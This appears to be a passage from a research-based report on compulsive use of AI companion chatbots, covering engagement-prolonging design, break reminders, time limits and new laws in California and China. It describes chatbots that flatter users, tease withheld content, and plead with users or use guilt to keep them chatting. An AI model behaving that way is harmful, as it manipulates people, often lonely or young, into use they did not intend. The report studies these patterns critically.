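The list shows what designers could do, with examples from real products, but the researchers describe the effects on users as hypothetical. One of the 37 patterns is the variable reward. The researchers rely on Shen and Yoon's review for this pattern, so its inclusion adds no new evidence for the slot-machine comparison. Another pattern is gamification, such as Replika's rewards for logging in on consecutive days.

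The list also covers follow-up questions. In one example, ChatGPT ends a reply with a teaser, offering to reveal something if the user wants to hear it. The teaser closely resembles Jessie's most effective reply, so the farewell experiment is some indirect evidence that teasers also prolong conversations with assistants. An ordinary offer, such as one to suggest more ways to cook potatoes, withholds nothing and may have less effect.

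Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, noticed a three-part routine in replies from general-purpose assistants, in which the chatbot praises the request, answers it, and then suggests something else to do. Their evidence includes the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, so the routine is well documented, but they did not test its effect.

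An experiment could separate the praise from the suggestion by comparing four versions of the same assistant:

| | Ends with a suggestion | Ends with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with praise | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| No praise | Version 3 | Version 4 |

If people chatted longer than they had planned mainly with versions 1 and 2, the validation would be responsible, and if they did so mainly with versions 1 and 3, the suggestions would be. Longer conversations alone would not show a problem, because some suggestions are useful.

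The only evidence that endless parallel chats strengthen compulsive use comes from users, such as those on Reddit who blamed the limitless supply of characters and topics. But someone may open many chats because they want to spend four hours in fictional worlds. If so, limiting the number of chats would only make each one longer.

### Break reminders, delays and time limits

Online casinos used pop-up reminders long before chatbots did. In 2015 Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths compared two pop-ups that appeared after 1,000 games in a row, using data from 1.6 million sessions on an online slot machine. A plain message led 0.67 per cent of the players who saw it to stop. A fuller message, which added that few people play for so long and that the odds don't improve with time, led 1.39 per cent to stop, about twice the share, but almost 99 in 100 players still carried on.

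A forced pause can even strengthen the urge to continue. In 2016 Alex Blaszczynski and colleagues had students play computer blackjack and interrupted some of them for three or eight minutes. Those who waited eight minutes reported a stronger craving to play than those who had no break. A chatbot that locks a user out in the middle of a story might have the same effect.

Interrupting people before they start may work better. In 2023 David Grüning and colleagues studied one sec, an app that makes people wait briefly when they try to open an app such as Instagram, then asks whether they still want to. People changed their minds 36 per cent of the time. In a follow-up experiment, the chance to back out mattered most, and a message encouraging reflection did little. The people in the first study had installed one sec themselves, so they already wanted to cut down, which makes them the right comparison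 for people who use a chatbot compulsively.

This evidence counts against the design of ChatGPT's break reminder, which OpenAI introduced in August 2025. Joshi and colleagues point out that the "keep chatting" option is a large black button, while the option to leave is small text that reads "This was helpful". If interruptions work by making it easy to leave, OpenAI should have made that option the more prominent one.

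Time limits that people set for themselves have better support, because they reduced social media use in the "Digital Addiction" experiment. People may respond differently to limits set by a company or government, because they can switch to another chatbot.

### Less agreement and less claimed emotion

Experiments provide some evidence that both of these changes make chatbots less appealing. People were less willing to return to the critical chatbot in the trials by Cheng and colleagues, and became less attached to the colder ones in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. Neither team measured whether people used a chatbot more than they meant to, so the results don't show whether these changes reduce compulsive use.

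Researchers also disagree about which features to remove. De Freitas would remove guilt appeals and displays of distress but keep validation, empathy and constant availability, which he thinks support healthy attachment. Someone who believes that validation is a supernormal stimulus would remove validation first. Joshi and colleagues suggest that chatbots should simulate emotion only for users who ask for it. This would protect people who want a tool, but those most drawn to a companion would probably ask for it.

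### What companies and laws require

Most current rules rely on reminders. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes California's two laws on companion chatbots, and *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (Xinhua, 2026) summarises China's rules.

| Rule | Start | Main requirement on breaks or time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy for ChatGPT | August 2025 | Suggests a break during long sessions |
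| New York's companion law | November 2025 | Tells users at the start, and every three hours of continued use, that the companion isn't human |
| Character.AI's policy | November 2025 | Ends open-ended chat for under-18s |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Reminds users known to be minors to take a break every three hours |
| China's rules on humanlike AI | July 2026 | Reminds users after two hours of continuous use and shows pop-ups at signs of dependency |
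| California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | January 2027, with most duties from July 2027 | Turns off memory and push notifications by default for children |

In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, which replaces SB 243's rules for minors, including the three-hour reminder. Companies will have to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it probably applies to some general-purpose assistants. The measures signed that day also limit chatbot sessions for children, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

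China's rules go further. They forbid companies to encourage addictive use, and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that they also ban AI romantic partners and virtual relatives for minors. The rules exempt chatbots for work, study and customer service.

Most people who need a reminder won't get one if it appears only after two or three hours of continuous use. The typical Character.AI user in the survey by Zhang and colleagues reported using it for less than an hour a day. The man with five virtual lovers, whose sleep and work suffered, spent about two hours a day with them in total, so he could have avoided even the Chinese reminder by taking a single break.

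California's default settings for children, which turn off memory, also go beyond the evidence. Users in the interview study said that being remembered made them feel closer to a companion, but in the four-week trial, memory made no clear difference to how much people liked the chatbot. The trial included only adults, though, and turning off memory also protects children's privacy.

China's pop-ups, which appear when a user shows signs of dependency, are more targeted, but companies have to decide which signs count. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations donated by users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out those that were purely role play. It found at least one behaviour associated with emotional overreliance, such as difficulty disengaging, in 63.2 per cent of the conversations, but visible harm in only 10.5 per cent. If a company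 interrupted every conversation that contained one of these behaviours, at most about one in six of the interrupted conversations (10.5 ÷ 63.2) would involve visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want companies to respond to repeated patterns and to start with milder measures.

### Distress from reminders and sudden removals

Even a well-timed reminder that a companion isn't human can upset people. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that such reminders could add to isolated people's distress. These people may also know this already. One man in the interview study said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists."

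Laws on break reminders often combine two kinds of message that may affect people differently. "You have been chatting for two hours" gives people information they may have lost track of. A Chinese law professor suggested to Xinhua the wording "This is a machine, not a real person", which may sound like a rebuke to someone who has no one else to talk to. Companies could randomly assign lonely users to one message or the other, then compare how they feel and whether they stop chatting. If the second message hurts people without shortening their sessions, legislators should drop it.

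Suddenly removing a companion can do more harm than a reminder does. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on the closure of the companion app Soulmate, in which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. De Freitas reports that signs of poor mental health were more common after the updates to Replika and ChatGPT in posts by people who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner.

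In *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, Zhang (2026) urges policymakers to support people who seek comfort from AI companions, in addition to regulating the companions. Companies that end access could also give users notice, let them save their chats and reduce access gradually. Character.AI did some of this in 2025. It announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors about four weeks ahead and limited them to two hours a day until the ban began.

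Removing a single feature also requires care. If a companion has begged its user to stay every night for a year and then starts saying a cheerful goodbye, it may seem like a different character, as some Replika companions did after an update. Companies could avoid this problem in new companions by never making them plead. For existing ones, they could explain the change in advance and tell users it doesn't mean the companion has stopped caring, although this would imply that the chatbot has feelings, which may not be true.
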